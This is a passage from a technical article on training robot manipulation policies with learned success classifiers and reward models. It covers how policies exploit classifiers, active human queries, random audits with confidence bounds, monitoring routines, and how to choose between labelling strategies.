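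Giving the person a better view is not enough if the classifier's images don't show the difference. Suppose a person uses a second camera to label 30 real grasps and 10 fake ones correctly, but all 40 look the same to the camera that supplies the classifier's images. The classifier can do no better than score them all 0.75, so the policy earns the same reward for a fake grasp as for a real one. The signs of this problem are near-identical images with conflicting labels and scores that settle at intermediate values. More labels won't help the classifier separate the images; it needs the second view as an input too. Zhao and colleagues used one camera at the side and one on the wrist.

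Physical tests can show whether a robot succeeded when images are ambiguous. In one task in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), a robot had to find a cube hidden under one of several cups and grasp it. The success check combined the gripper's width after closing with the wrist camera's view of the object. If the gripper closes completely, it can't be holding the cube, even if the image suggests that it is.

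*CAPEX* (2026) includes instructions for a robot-controlling model on how to test a grasp when no camera shows the object. The robot lifts its hand by 5 cm, and the grasp counts as real if the fingers keep contact and the gripper's opening stays steady. The instructions also include a caution about thin objects, on which the fingers can close a further centimetre while the grasp holds. A narrowing gripper therefore means a slip only if the object has also stopped moving with the hand.

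### Which signals exposed false successes in simulation

*How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, June 2026) compared two sources of evidence about robot failures that had been recorded as successes. A simulated two-armed robot passed a cube from one hand to the other or inserted a peg into a socket. Bedi shifted the objects slightly and varied their friction so that some attempts failed for physical reasons. A simple check based on the robot's joints determined which attempts were recorded as successes, while the simulator kept the true outcomes. Of the 500 recorded successes for each task, 238 cube transfers and 159 peg insertions had actually failed.

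One detector used 39 statistics of the arm joints' speeds over the whole attempt. The other used the object's horizontal and vertical position and its area in pixels, all from the final camera image. Bedi tested both on 150 recorded successes per task. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Task | False successes caught from joint speeds | Caught from the final image | Real successes wrongly rejected from joint speeds | Wrongly rejected from the final image |
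|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | 69 of 71 (97%) | 70 of 71 (99%) | 2 of 79 | 1 of 79 |
| Peg insertion | 31 of 48 (65%) | 45 of 48 (94%) | 19 of 102 | 1 of 102 |

Both detectors therefore worked well for the cube, but only the image detector was reliable for the peg. Adding force data to the joint speeds made no measurable difference.

Bedi warns that the joint results are optimistic. The simulator added no sensor noise, and the differences the detector relied on were tiny. In the first 100 time steps of the cube task, the average value of one speed measure was 0.8598 for real successes and 0.8608 for false ones. Noise in a real robot's sensors would hide a difference this small. The failed transfers also changed the load on the arm, which makes them easier to detect than a truly silent failure. In the peg task, a scripted controller moved towards the peg's true position, so its movements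 already contained information about how far Bedi had shifted the peg. A learned policy would move differently. The study covers two tasks, one random seed and only one or two kinds of failure in each task.

The good result for images may not carry over to a success classifier either. Bedi's false successes had passed a check that used no camera, so the image was independent evidence. A policy that exploits an image classifier reaches states that look right in that camera's images. Independent evidence would then come from another camera, the gripper width or a lift test. The object was also easy to find because it was brightly coloured and the rendered image was clean, whereas a real arm might have blocked the view.

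### Why the share of "yes" answers misleads

Under the top-score rule, the share of "yes" answers can be almost unrelated to the classifier's accuracy, because the program chooses the pictures for their scores. Suppose the classifier reports 40 successes between two questions. If 38 are real and score 0.95, while 2 are false and score 0.97, the program shows the person a false one and the person answers "no". If this continues, the share of "yes" answers is 0%, although 95% of the reported successes are real. If instead 20 real ones score 0.97 and 20 false ones score 0.95 each time, every answer is "yes", although half of the reported successes are false.

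The share of "yes" answers also changes with the robot's skill and the time between questions. A robot that has never reached the coaster gets only "no" answers, even if its classifier is excellent, because the highest-scoring image it can show may have scored just 0.1. A longer interval gives the robot more chances to succeed, but also more chances to produce a failure that scores higher than the success.

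The answers in AVID are easier to interpret. The robot asks about every attempt that ends with a score above 0.8, so the share of "yes" answers to those questions shows how often a reported success was real. The extra questions after a "no" don't belong in this count, because the robot was moving at random by then.

A classifier can be highly accurate before the robot starts practising and still report many false successes during practice. The classifiers in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* generally exceed 95% accuracy on an evaluation set, and the researchers may collect extra examples to fix the remaining errors. Suppose an evaluation set has 200 successes and 1,000 failures, like the training data. A classifier that labelled everything a failure would be 83% accurate. One with 95% accuracy would make 60 errors, and if all of them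 were false positives, it would accept 6% of failures. During practice with a 10% success rate, 100 attempts would then produce 10 real successes and about 5 false ones, so roughly a third of the reported successes would be false.

### A random audit

The person can directly measure what share of the classifier's reported successes are false by checking a random sample of them. For RAQ, a reported success could be an attempt whose final image scores above 0.8. In VICE-RAQ the scores drift, so it makes more sense to sample from the tenth of attempts that earned the most reward. The sample should contain one image per attempt, because 60 neighbouring frames from three attempts are closer to three observations than to 60.

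Suppose the person checks 60 reported successes and finds no errors. If a share $p$ of all reported successes were false, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^{60}$. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} = 0.049.$$

If a sample of 60 checks is clean, the false share is below about 5% with 95% confidence, because a share above 4.9% would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. For a clean sample, dividing 3 by the number of checks approximates this upper limit.

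Errors in the sample raise the limit quickly:

| Errors in 60 checks | Estimated false share | Upper limit, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 12.4% |

With three errors, the best estimate is that one in twenty reported successes is false, but a rate of one in eight would also be consistent with the result. The person would have to check 153 reported successes and find no more than three errors to bring the upper limit on that rate below 5%.

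The person labelling should record the kind of each error as well as the number of errors. Three pictures of the same trick are more worrying than three unrelated near misses, which may do little harm, because the policy can learn to repeat the trick. A single kind of error can also become more common while overall success rises, as the wrong-drawer openings did for Luo and colleagues.

Checking 60 pictures at 5 seconds each takes 5 minutes, though video or a second camera view will take longer. The checks should use the best evidence available, because a person who looks only at the classifier's camera view can mistake the same failures for successes again. If the robot has reported fewer than 60 successes, the person can check all of them.

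An audit measures the current policy and classifier, and both keep changing. Small audits also detect only large changes. If one audit finds 3 errors in 60 pictures and the next finds 9 in 60, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.13, so the increase could be due to chance. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes an alternative in which the researchers labelled validation samples at a constant rate during training. They used the samples to measure progress, then added them to the reward model's training data. A robot's training program could do the same with audited pictures, as long as it records the audit result before training on them and doesn't reuse them in a later audit.

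Checking reported successes doesn't reveal the ones the classifier missed, so the person should also check about 20 random attempts that it rejected. If none of them succeeded, then with 95% confidence fewer than 14% of all rejected attempts were successes. This limit is loose, but if the classifier rejects a whole kind of success that the robot regularly reaches, the sample will often include an example.

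### A monitoring routine

For every question, the program should log the picture, the answer, the step number, and the score before and after retraining. For every attempt, it should log the highest and final scores, the critic's estimate at the start, and a final picture from a second camera if there is one. It should also save the policy, the critic, and the classifier at regular intervals so the person can go back to an earlier version, and none of this logging or saving takes human time.

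Four plots cover most of the faults above:

- The score of each queried image, with "yes" and "no" in different colours.
- The scores of the ten held-out successes and the ten ordinary failures.
- The share of the robot's images that score above 0.99.
- The reward per attempt next to the success rate from the person's random checks.

If the system asks only about states rated above a threshold, it also helps to plot the rolling shares of "yes", "no" and no question, as Smith and colleagues did. The last plot in the list matters most. If the reward rises but the checked success rate doesn't, the policy is probably exploiting the classifier. If the success rate rises but the reward doesn't, the classifier is probably rejecting real successes.

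In a three-hour run, the person could check ten random attempts every half hour and do a full audit after two hours and at the end. The following limits are rules of thumb, since no published experiment has compared them.

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| A new trick appears, or the robot's behaviour suddenly changes | Double the query rate for the next half hour |
| Three "no" answers in a row to the same trick in RAQ | Check the two scores in the table above before asking again |
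| Ten "yes" answers in a row to the same kind of success | Move half of the questions to lower-scoring or unfamiliar states |
| Random checks find successes among the rejected attempts | Add them to the positives and ask about lower-scoring states |
| An audit finds three errors of the same kind | Label more examples of that trick and repeat the audit |
| The person often can't tell what a picture shows | Pause the run and improve the view |
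| The reward keeps rising for an hour while checked success falls | Stop the run |

Raising the query rate helps only if the classifier learns from the answers. If an image keeps its high score after people reject it, more frequent queries will produce more of the same pictures. In VICE-RAQ, the remedy for a new trick is more classifier updates rather than more frequent queries.

The person should also stop training immediately if the trick could damage the robot or its surroundings. After a stop, it is usually better to return to the last saved policy and critic that passed a check, because the current ones may no longer reach any real success. The replay buffer can stay if the program recomputes its rewards with the corrected classifier. Before training resumes, the person should recheck any answers they gave from a misleading view, because those answers would teach the classifier to rate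 the same trick as a success again.

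## Choosing between queries, labels collected beforehand and ready-made reward models

Active queries and the monitoring that goes with them need somebody near the robot for most of the run. Many recent systems instead use either a large set of labelled images that an operator records before training, or a general reward model that somebody else has already trained on recordings of many tasks.

### A thousand labels in five minutes

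HIL-SERL, the system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trains its success classifier on 200 positive and 1,000 negative images from about ten attempts. An operator steers the arm by remote control for roughly 10 seconds per attempt, and collecting all the images takes around 5 minutes. The classifier gives a reward of 1 when it classifies the task as done and 0 otherwise.

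Labelling can be this fast because nobody looks at individual images. In *PAKT*, the operator holds down a button while the robot is in a successful state, and the program labels frames from that period as successes and all others as failures.

This weakens one of the original arguments for active queries, that they save labelling time. At 5 seconds per answer, answering the 75 questions in the 2019 bookshelf experiment takes slightly longer than collecting HIL-SERL's 1,200 labels. The comparison makes HIL-SERL look more efficient than it is, though, because its labels come from ten attempts in which neighbouring frames are nearly identical, while each of the 75 answers concerned a different stretch of the robot's own behaviour.

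| System | Labelled successes | Labelled failures | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 200 | 1,000 | 1 to 2.5 hours for most tasks, 6 for a timing belt | 100% success on every task |
| HACTS | 200 | About 1,000 | 55 minutes | 80% in ten trials |
| PAKT | About 1,500 per task | About 3,000 per task | Not comparable | 98% to 100% on four tasks, 100 trials per policy |

These results depend on more than the classifier, because all three systems also start from 20 to 30 demonstrations, and on nearly every task an operator takes over when the robot goes wrong. *HACTS* started from a policy that already closed the bin in 50% of trials, and with ten trials the rise to 80% could be chance (p = 0.35). When *PAKT* repeated HIL-SERL's memory-module task on its own robot, HIL-SERL averaged 88% success over five training runs, compared with 100% originally.

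### What a frozen classifier gains and loses

PAKT's operator deliberately records near-misses, such as a memory module that is only partly inserted, seated unevenly or touching the wrong slot. These examples matter because a discounted reward of 0 or 1 favours whatever the classifier accepts soonest. PAKT discounts rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step, at ten steps a second, and its trained robot takes about 4 seconds to insert the module. Measured from the start of the attempt, the discounted reward for a real success is therefore about $0.97^{40} = 0.30$. Suppose the classifier also accepts a half-inserted module after 2 seconds, and the first reward ends the attempt, as in HACTS. The discounted reward for that failure is $0.97^{20} = 0.54$, so training will favour it over a real success, even though both receive a reward of 1.

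The threshold also matters, and papers can state it on different scales. PAKT requires a score above 0.85, while HACTS describes its threshold as a logit of 0.85, which corresponds to a score of 0.70.

PAKT freezes the classifier once policy training begins, so nobody has to answer questions about success after that. An image gets the same reward throughout the run, which keeps stored rewards consistent and means the critic doesn't have to unlearn old ones. The threshold also keeps its meaning, unlike in VICE-RAQ, where the scores drift.

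With labels collected beforehand, the classifier can't learn from errors that only the trained policy reveals. An operator can anticipate a half-inserted module, but probably not every way a policy might exploit the classifier. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, likewise notes that a pretrained reward model's accuracy on existing recordings doesn't guarantee reliability once training drives the policy into new states.

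PAKT's tasks probably give the policy few chances to use such tricks. The part is already in the gripper, its starting position varies by only 2 cm in each horizontal direction, and an attempt lasts at most 20 seconds. The cameras are on the wrist, where the forearm is unlikely to block them. Half of every training batch comes from demonstrations and corrections, so the policy learns from real successes from the start. An operator can also take over if the arm starts behaving oddly. A robot handling a mug on an open table, with a fixed camera and nobody watching, would have none of these protections.

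### Updating the classifier from confirmations

A frozen classifier can also fail because the room changes. *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) starts with a trained success classifier and updates it during practice using an operator's confirmations of success. Only frames the operator confirms become new positive examples. Every other frame is provisionally labelled a failure, even if the classifier scored it highly and the robot received a reward for it. A false positive therefore can't become a positive training example unless the operator confirms it.

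The system has two further safeguards. The classifier must give a high score to several frames in a row before the robot earns a reward, which filters out single-frame errors. A retrained classifier must also pass an accuracy test on held-out images before it can influence the reward, and its influence then increases gradually.

As in VICE-RAQ, a person supplies the positives and the robot's unconfirmed experience supplies the negatives. A success that the operator overlooks is therefore labelled as a failure. If the operator confirms a success in image $o$ with probability $q(o)$, then

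$$\Pr(\text{confirmed} \mid o) = q(o)\,\Pr(\text{success} \mid o).$$

If $q(o)$ is the same for every image, the classifier can still rank successes above failures. But suppose the operator confirms 90% of successes when the mug's handle is visible and 30% when it is hidden. A classifier that fits these labels perfectly will score the first group 0.9 and the second 0.3, although the task is done in both.

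Zhang and colleagues tested their system on six tasks with two kinds of robot arm and a change of lighting. After the change, the updated classifier came to agree with the operator's confirmations again, while the fixed one still agreed poorly. This is useful evidence for continuing to label during training. But the test can't reveal the bias in the formula, because it compares the classifier with the confirmations rather than the true outcomes.

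### Reward models that need only an instruction

A general visual reward model scores a recording of the robot against a written instruction, so the user doesn't have to photograph anything. Finding enough failures to train such a model is difficult because public robot recordings mostly show successes. *RoboReward* creates failures from successful recordings by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. In reinforcement learning on real robots, its 8-billion-parameter model worked better than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and came closer to rewards from a person. None of the models in its benchmark did well on every task.

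Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, compare two images instead. Their model, VLAC, estimates how much closer the second is to completing the task. For a successful video of $T$ frames, the training label for moving from frame $i$ to frame $i + \Delta t$ is

$$c = \frac{\Delta t}{T-i}.$$

In a 100-frame video, going from frame 20 to frame 60 covers 40 of the remaining 80 frames, so the label is 0.5. Swapping the two frames gives a negative label. The training data contain more than 4,000 hours of video of people and robots performing tasks, and nobody has to mark progress by hand.

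On four real tasks, robots that learned from VLAC's rewards went from about 30% to 90% success within 200 attempts. With human help during practice, they learned more efficiently and reached up to 100%. These are strong results for a reward with no task-specific classifier, but the progress labels rely on each recording showing an efficient success. Reversed pairs and mismatched instructions provide negatives, but they are a poor substitute for recordings of a robot skilfully doing the wrong thing.

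Training a model specifically to detect robot failures doesn't necessarily help. *FailBench* (2026) compared such specialists with general-purpose models, and every specialist scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. Five of the specialists could be compared directly with the models they were trained from, and all five were worse. A classifier for one task on one table is a different case because it only needs to work there.

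### Success and wrong-drawer openings rise together

In their drawer experiment, Luo and colleagues trained policies against ready-made reward models. As they used it, the model from *Robometer* (2026) receives eight frames of an attempt and outputs the probability of success at the last frame. Training against it, as described earlier, raised wrong-drawer openings about as much as success. Training against RoboReward raised success by 5.9 percentage points and wrong-drawer openings by 11.6.

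Robometer's developers recommend a more elaborate reward that combines estimated progress with a penalty for each step and ends the attempt once the success probability exceeds 0.6. This reward didn't help either. Success rose by 5.7 points, but wrong-drawer openings rose by 11.1. In a separate set of drawer attempts, the success test accepted 89% of wrong-drawer openings but only 73% of real successes.

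Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. If the acceptance rates above applied to that policy, the test would accept about 12.6 successes and 12.5 wrong-drawer openings per 100 attempts. About half of the reported successes would be false, and any other failures the test accepted would raise that share.

### Predicting which failures will grow

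Luo and colleagues' exponential rule, which the forearm example used earlier, becomes simpler when training changes the policy only slightly. Let $\bar r_c$ be the average reward of one kind of outcome, $\bar r$ the average over all the starting policy's attempts, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for changing the policy. The frequency of that outcome then changes by a fraction of roughly

$$\frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}.$$

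On the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer openings and 0.32 for all attempts. With $\beta = 10$, successes would become about 3.2% more frequent and wrong-drawer openings about 2.9% more frequent.

The right average depends on which outcomes can replace each other. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while a similar cube stood nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so wrong stacks mainly replaced correct ones. In one arrangement, Robometer gave wrong stacks an average score of 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong stacks would increase, and training raised them from 20% to 69%. When they swapped the two cubes, training with the same reward model eliminated wrong stacks, because the model gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one position, whichever cube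 was there.

This gives users a test to run before training:

1. Record a few hundred attempts by the starting policy.
2. Label each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score them all with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace.

The test used 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Its result was correct in all nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers had made the prediction before training. On a real robot, a person can supply the labels by watching the videos.

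The test can detect only failures that somebody has defined and that the starting policy already produces. In the tray task, Guan and colleagues classified the low camera's setting as having no blind spot, based on their original test images. When they used the judge to select the policy's training data, cubes still in the gripper made up 81% of the failures the judge accepted. The starting policy's failures are useful evidence about the first part of a run, but they can't replace later audits.

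### Repairing the reward without labels

Luo and colleagues also removed the wrong-object problem in simulation. After each attempt, their program copies the final scene, puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, then renders the frames again and gives them to Robometer. If the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new frames show both drawers as they were at the beginning, so the apparent progress disappears.

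The average score for wrong-drawer openings fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the average for all attempts. Training on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and left wrong-drawer openings almost unchanged. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had rewarded the wrong cube, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong stacks disappeared. On the real arm, policies trained on the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on the ordinary Robometer reward.

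Simpler repairs failed. Giving no reward whenever another object moved also took reward away from successful attempts, which often nudged the neighbouring drawers. Using Robometer to score both drawers and subtracting the scores still ranked wrong-drawer openings above successes. Rendering the scene again without resetting the objects didn't help, so the improvement came from the reset.

A physical robot can't practise with this reward directly, because its camera can't photograph the scene with only the drawer returned to its starting position. The repair also targets only one kind of mistake, and it wouldn't help when the arm hides the correct object, because the arm would still hide it in the new frames.

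Top-score queries would probably expose the wrong-drawer failures on a real robot too, although Luo and colleagues did not test such queries. Suppose successes and wrong-drawer openings have the same spread of scores, as Robometer's results roughly suggest, and no other failure scores as high. At the starting policy's rates, the highest-scoring attempt would be a wrong-drawer opening about 45% of the time, so five questions would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. This estimate is rough because the highest score depends on the extremes of the two groups, not their averages.

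After a failure is found, the reward still has to be corrected. A few dozen answers may be too few to change a large pretrained model, and retraining it could make its scores less accurate elsewhere. Training a small success classifier on the answers and multiplying its score by the pretrained model's seems more practical. Luo and colleagues did something similar with a classifier trained on simulator labels. That classifier gave wrong-drawer openings below-average scores, and training with it raised the success rate without making those openings more common.

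### Letting a model label most outcomes

Another way to save human time is to let a model label the outcomes and ask a person only about some of them. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, did this with 995 recorded attempts. An automatic detector counted the successfully handled items in each attempt, and the program compared this count with the operator's. The two counts agreed on 573 attempts, and an annotator reviewed the other 422. The ranking of the four policies was the same when the researchers used only the reviewed attempts.

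Reviewing 42% of attempts is reasonable for a benchmark, but it would be too much work during training. Such a review also misses errors that the detector and the operator both make. PhAIL used the labels to evaluate policies, so no policy was learning to exploit the detector.

Methods that learn from preferences have saved more labels. *Preference VLM* (2025) uses a vision-language model to judge which of two robot behaviours is better, and asks people to judge selected pairs. It also uses their answers to adapt the model to the task. The method matched or exceeded earlier ones with up to 50% fewer human labels, and reusing an adapted model for a similar task reduced the labels needed by 75%. A version without human answers performed poorly because a filter meant to remove the model's mistakes amplified them.

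*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, 2026) uses a smaller model to label pairs and sends only the pairs that model is uncertain about to an outside labeler. This reduced the number of outside answers by up to 80% across several manipulation tasks, with results at least as good as those of earlier preference methods. The savings may not carry over to success labels, because these answers were comparisons.

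Selecting queries by uncertainty also means that the person never sees confident mistakes, as in the mug example. *DAPPER* (2025) notes that vision-language models tend to be overconfident when they choose between robot behaviours. In the drawer task, RoboReward gave wrong-drawer openings an average score of 0.95, the same as real successes. A system that asked a person only about scores near 0.5 would probably have accepted most of the wrong-drawer openings.

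A high score or a resemblance to success can trigger a query instead. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) compares the robot's movements with an expert's and calls a vision-language model only when they are similar enough to look promising. In those attempts, a small difference in an object's position may separate success from failure. The filter is meant to save computation, and the system doesn't ask a person for labels. But the same filter could choose pictures for a person to label, much as the top-score rule does, while the model handled the obvious failures.

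Operators who take over from a robot also produce labels without extra work, because a takeover usually means something has gone wrong. *ValueFormer* (2026) used 134 recorded attempts with 333 takeovers, and held out 24 attempts for testing. With manual labels alone, its detector flagged 35% of mistakes before the operator reacted. Adding labels from takeovers raised this to 95% at the same rate of false alarms, and increased the typical warning time from 1.2 to 2.4 seconds. Since takeovers also defined the mistakes in the test, the result partly measures how well the detector predicts this operator's habits.

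### How long a person can stay

To avoid the human bottleneck, Liu et al. built AutoSERL, which replaces human takeovers with automatic ones. If the arm strays too far from a single recorded demonstration, the program steers it back. If the arm gets stuck near the object, the program moves it back to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. On five of six tasks, the robot reached 100% success at least as quickly as with HIL-SERL.

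A person still labelled success and failure by hand during AutoSERL's training. This is manageable when a robot learns to plug in a USB connector in 8 minutes, but becomes harder with longer tasks. A system could use automatic takeovers to reduce human interventions and active queries to reduce labelling.

Answering a few questions takes a person less effort than supervising continuously, but the answers only establish whether the task is done. A supervisor who takes over demonstrates how to recover, and difficult assembly tasks may need those demonstrations however good the reward is.

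Queries don't remove the limit on training length either. At the bookshelf task's rate, an eight-hour night would produce 200 questions. The program could save them until morning, but the policy might spend the night exploiting a false positive that one answer would have corrected. For unattended practice, it is safer to use a frozen classifier and a check that doesn't depend on the classifier's camera, then audit the reported successes in the morning.

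### Matching the method to the task

The acceptable error rate depends on what happens after a false positive. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) studied robots that carry out a series of commands and use a success detector to decide when to start the next one. Randomly corrupting 10% of the detector's outputs did no harm. At 30% and 50%, false positives hurt performance severely, while false negatives had a moderate effect. The false positives probably did so much harm because the robot moved on before finishing the previous step. These errors were random, and a real detector's errors may do more damage.

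No published experiment appears to compare queries, labels collected beforehand and ready-made reward models on the same task, so the choices below are judgments based on separate results.

| Task | New kinds of failure | Cost of a false success | Person available | Length of training | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a part already in the gripper | Few | Moderate | At the robot throughout | 1 to 3 hours | Label at least 1,000 images beforehand, include near-misses and freeze the classifier |
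| Push a mug or shelve a book in front of a fixed camera | Many | Low | Every few minutes | 1 to 4 hours | Seed photographs and top-score queries |
| Practise while the lighting changes | Some | Low | At the robot throughout | Several hours | Labels collected beforehand, then corrections during training |
| Handle whichever object an instruction names | Mainly the wrong object | Moderate | Before training and for audits | Hours to days | A ready-made model that passes the test on the starting policy, or one combined with a small classifier |
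| Complete several stages in order | Some | High, because later stages depend on it | At the keyboard throughout | About an hour | A question after every reported success |
| Practise overnight | Hard to foresee | Low | Next morning | 8 hours or more | A frozen classifier, an independent sensor check and a morning audit |
| Work where a mistake could cause injury or serious damage | Any | Very high | Before training | Any | Simulation or questions about imagined states before real practice |

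If a task fits more than one row, the choice should usually depend on how much harm a false success could do. A robot that could bend a connector's pins shouldn't practise overnight just because its classifier did well on recorded images.

The operator can also switch methods during a run. If an audit shows that the policy has found a trick the frozen classifier accepts, the operator can pause training, add examples of the trick to the classifier's training data, and start asking people to label the states the classifier rates highest. The images collected beforehand then become the initial training examples, and the new labels get extra weight.
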